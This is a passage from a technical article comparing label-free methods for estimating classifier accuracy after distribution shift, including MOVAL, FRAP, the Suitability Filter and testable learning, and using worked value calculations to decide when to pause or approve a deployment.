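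*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. The researchers trained eight networks to tell objects at sea, such as ships and buoys, from reflections off the waves. Each network learned from one short recording and then classified 70 others, made at different times and in different sea conditions. The researchers averaged the estimation errors so that recordings with high and low true error rates counted equally.

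| Method | Average error with two classes (points) | Average error with five classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.09 | 31.82 |
| Zang and colleagues' best method | 2.17 | 6.20 |

The confidence-based methods were most misleading on the recordings where the networks did worst, because the networks' confidence stayed high even as they predicted some classes too often and others too rarely. Zang and colleagues detect this by using optimal transport to compare the predicted probabilities with the class proportions in the training recording. If half the training signals came from objects but the network classifies only 20% of the new signals as objects, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, provided the true proportions haven't changed.

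That condition is a serious limitation, because if fewer ships really are passing, the method will count the change as errors. It can also miss errors that cancel out, as when the network classifies 100 buoys as waves and 100 waves as buoys. Even its average error of 2.17 points amounts to about 0.24 units of value at k = 10 for a classifier that answers every case.

The best method also depends on the data. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled source cases to learn which combinations of logits tend to accompany correct predictions. The table compares one version of this method with three others, again by average error in points. The first two datasets are photographs and the third is Amazon reviews.

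| Target data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 4.82 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-100C, corrupted photographs | 9.46 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| Amazon reviews, a different mix of cases | 3.70 | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |

Thresholded confidence was nearly the best on the newly collected photographs but the worst on the Amazon reviews. Without labels from the new conditions, a team can't tell which column to trust.

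### MOVAL and estimates for each class

A single correction for all classes can hide large errors in some of them. A classifier trained on few melanomas might be overconfident about harmless moles and underconfident about melanomas, yet have the right average confidence. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this with a tool called MOVAL in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. For each class, the simplest version of MOVAL fits a temperature that makes average confidence equal accuracy on the source validation cases the classifier assigns to that class. It then applies these temperatures to the target cases. The full version averages several such estimates, based on different confidence scores and correction methods.

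The researchers tested MOVAL on 197 shifts, mostly corrupted photographs but also skin images from seven collections that the classifier hadn't trained on. The average error in estimated accuracy was 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. The researchers chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure, so a team that had to choose in advance might get less accurate estimates.

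MOVAL was much less accurate at estimating precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, with an average error of 24.10 points. A team needs precision to work out the value of accepted positive predictions. At k = 10, an error of that size changes the estimated value of each accepted positive prediction by about 2.65 units. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise against relying on MOVAL alone where precision is the priority.

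MOVAL is designed for changes in how hospitals acquire images, such as a different scanner. It works best when the patients are similar and the class definitions are the same. For more severe shifts, the MOVAL paper recommends checking the estimate on a small labelled sample from the target data and recalibrating if necessary.

### Agreement between models

Another approach trains a second model with the same design and data but a different random starting point, and uses the rate at which the two models disagree as an estimate of the error rate. Suppose both models are wrong on a share e of cases and give the same wrong answer on a share s. If they never give two different wrong answers to the same case, they disagree on a share

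D = 2(e − s)

The rate at which two models disagree equals their error rate only when they share exactly half their errors. If each is wrong on 10% of cases and both are wrong on 8%, they disagree on only 4%. Treating that 4% as the error rate at k = 10 gives an estimated value of 0.56 for using either model on every case, but the true value is −0.10.

After a shift, both models are likely to make many of the same errors because they learned from the same cases. If a new department appears, both may send all its requests to the same wrong place. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, warn that agreement can even increase while the predictions are consistently wrong.

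FRAP compares the classifier with an outside foundation model, such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. It first adjusts the foundation model's temperature to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident about the case, and measures how well the classifier agrees with the average. FRAP counts cases with agreement below a cutoff as errors, and uses labelled source cases to choose the cutoff.

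With CLIP as the outside model, FRAP's average error was 6.53 points, barely better than the next-best method's 6.72. With SigLIP, it was 7.32. An outside model is less likely to share the classifier's errors, but it may contain little information about a specialised task, and it can't account for a change in a company's refund policy.

### Testing for harmful shift

A test for any shift checks whether the source and target inputs differ by more than chance would explain. With enough cases, it can detect changes that don't affect value, such as customers ending their messages with "cheers" instead of "regards". It can also miss harmful changes, as in the refund example.

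The size of a detected change is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* simulates a music service. In week 6 of the simulation, a join failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have improved the model very little. Correcting a change in how the system classified payments would have improved the model the most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records to normal would have lowered the F1 score.

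A test for harmful shift has to estimate the effect on the classifier's performance. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed one that works without target labels, in five steps:

1. Choose a margin m, the largest acceptable fall in accuracy.
2. For each case, calculate signals that tend to differ between correct and wrong predictions. The researchers used 12, including confidence, entropy and the gap between the two highest logits.
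3. Use separate labelled source cases to fit a logistic regression that converts the signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.
4. Average these probabilities over the source test data and over the unlabelled target data.
5. Test statistically whether the target average is no more than m below the source average.

The test starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than m. If the data reject that assumption, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise it returns "inconclusive". An inconclusive result may mean that accuracy has fallen too far or just that there are too few cases. The classifier therefore passes only if there is evidence that its accuracy has not fallen too far, whereas it passes an ordinary shift test if there is no evidence of a shift.

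The largest experiment used satellite images of land use, with a margin of zero and a 5% significance level. In about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 runs, the classifier's accuracy was more than 3 points lower on the target data, and the filter never returned "suitable" in those runs. It was occasionally wrong when the drop was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the target data, the filter returned "suitable" at least 80% of the time.

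The number of runs makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The experiment paired each of 46 sets of target images, 30 of them from shifted conditions, with 210 combinations of source data and three versions of the classifier. Because the runs reuse these sets, the perfect record covers far fewer than 8,400 independent shifts.

The filter's 5% limit on false approvals also applies only if the probabilities from step 3 are right on average for both datasets. If they aren't, Pouget and colleagues replace the margin with

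m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_target

where each Δ is the average estimated probability minus the actual accuracy. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the estimates are 1 point too high on the test data and 4 points too high on the target data. The corrected margin is −1, so the classifier would need an estimated accuracy at least 1 point higher on the target data than on the test data. But measuring Δ_target takes labelled target cases, and the experiments left this correction out.

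A team that cares about value should run the filter on accepted predictions and set the margin from the break-even accuracy. At k = 20, Model A can lose only 1.8 points of accepted accuracy before it becomes harmful. If the filter reliably withholds approval only when accuracy has fallen 3 points further than the margin, the team would have to set the margin at −1.2 to catch that loss reliably. Model A would then have to look more accurate on the new data than on the old to be approved. Pouget and colleagues limit their method to covariate shift and to uses where average performance is the main concern. They exclude safety-critical uses where each individual case matters.

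### Refusing a whole dataset

Testable learning offers a mathematical guarantee instead of an estimate. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines an algorithm that receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs, and may refuse the whole target dataset. Rejectron, by contrast, rejects individual cases. To prevent the algorithm from simply refusing everything, the definition requires it to accept with probability at least 1 − δ whenever the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. If it accepts, it produces a classifier whose target error is at most

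ψ(λ) + ε

with the same probability. Here ε is a small tolerance, and ψ is a function that depends on the algorithm. λ is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in the chosen family can achieve. If the best compromise is wrong on 2% of source cases and 4% of target cases, λ is 6%.

Nobody can calculate λ without target labels. When λ is small, one rule works well in both settings, and the guarantee is useful. When the new business handles refunds differently, no single rule can suit both businesses, so λ is large. If the inputs still look the same as before, the algorithm has to accept them, and its guarantee then allows a high error rate. The formula states the assumption about the shift explicitly, but the guarantee still depends on it.

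*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and to predicting numbers. For bounded training distributions, its algorithms run about as fast as the best known ones for learning without a shift. Both papers' guarantees cover only classifiers trained by their own algorithms, so a company can't use them to certify one it has already bought. The guarantees put an upper limit on total error. At k = 10, a classifier that answers every case is guaranteed to have positive value only if that limit is below 9.1%.

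### Using the estimates

An estimate made without labels can be a good reason to pause the classifier. Confidence-based estimates tend to be too optimistic after a shift, so if thresholded confidence gives a negative value, the true value is probably negative too. A team should also investigate when it finds kinds of input that were absent from the source data, when its data system reports a fault, or when estimates based on different assumptions disagree widely. For example, if importance weighting gives a value of 0.35 and the class-proportion method gives −0.10, at least one of their assumptions must be wrong.

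An alarm doesn't have to be right most of the time to justify a pause. Suppose that when the routing company's alarm goes off, Model A's accepted accuracy either is still 97% or has fallen to 80%. At k = 10 and 60% coverage, the model's value is 0.402 in the first case and −0.72 in the second. Pausing is better if the chance that accuracy has fallen is above 0.402/(0.402 + 0.72), or about 36%.

The pause can be short because A can keep classifying requests in the background while staff route all of them. About 165 requests must arrive to supply the 99 that A would accept, which the earlier test needs. If nothing was wrong with A, the company loses about $332 in savings over that period, plus the cost of having a second person check the labels. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, leaving A in use for one day of 1,000 requests costs $3,600.

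Approving a deployment is harder. The average errors in the researchers' own tests were 1.70 points for counterfactual testing with missing values, 2.17 for the radar method with two classes, 3.09 for MOVAL and 6.53 for FRAP. Individual estimates can be much less accurate. These averages cover all cases, and the errors could be larger or smaller among accepted predictions. At k = 1, Model A's margin is so wide that even a 7-point error would rarely matter. At k = 10, an estimate could support approval only if it showed almost no fall and the team had good reason to trust its assumption about the shift. At k = 20 or more, A's margin is smaller than the average error of most of these methods, so the company should keep A out of use until it has enough labelled requests from the new conditions.
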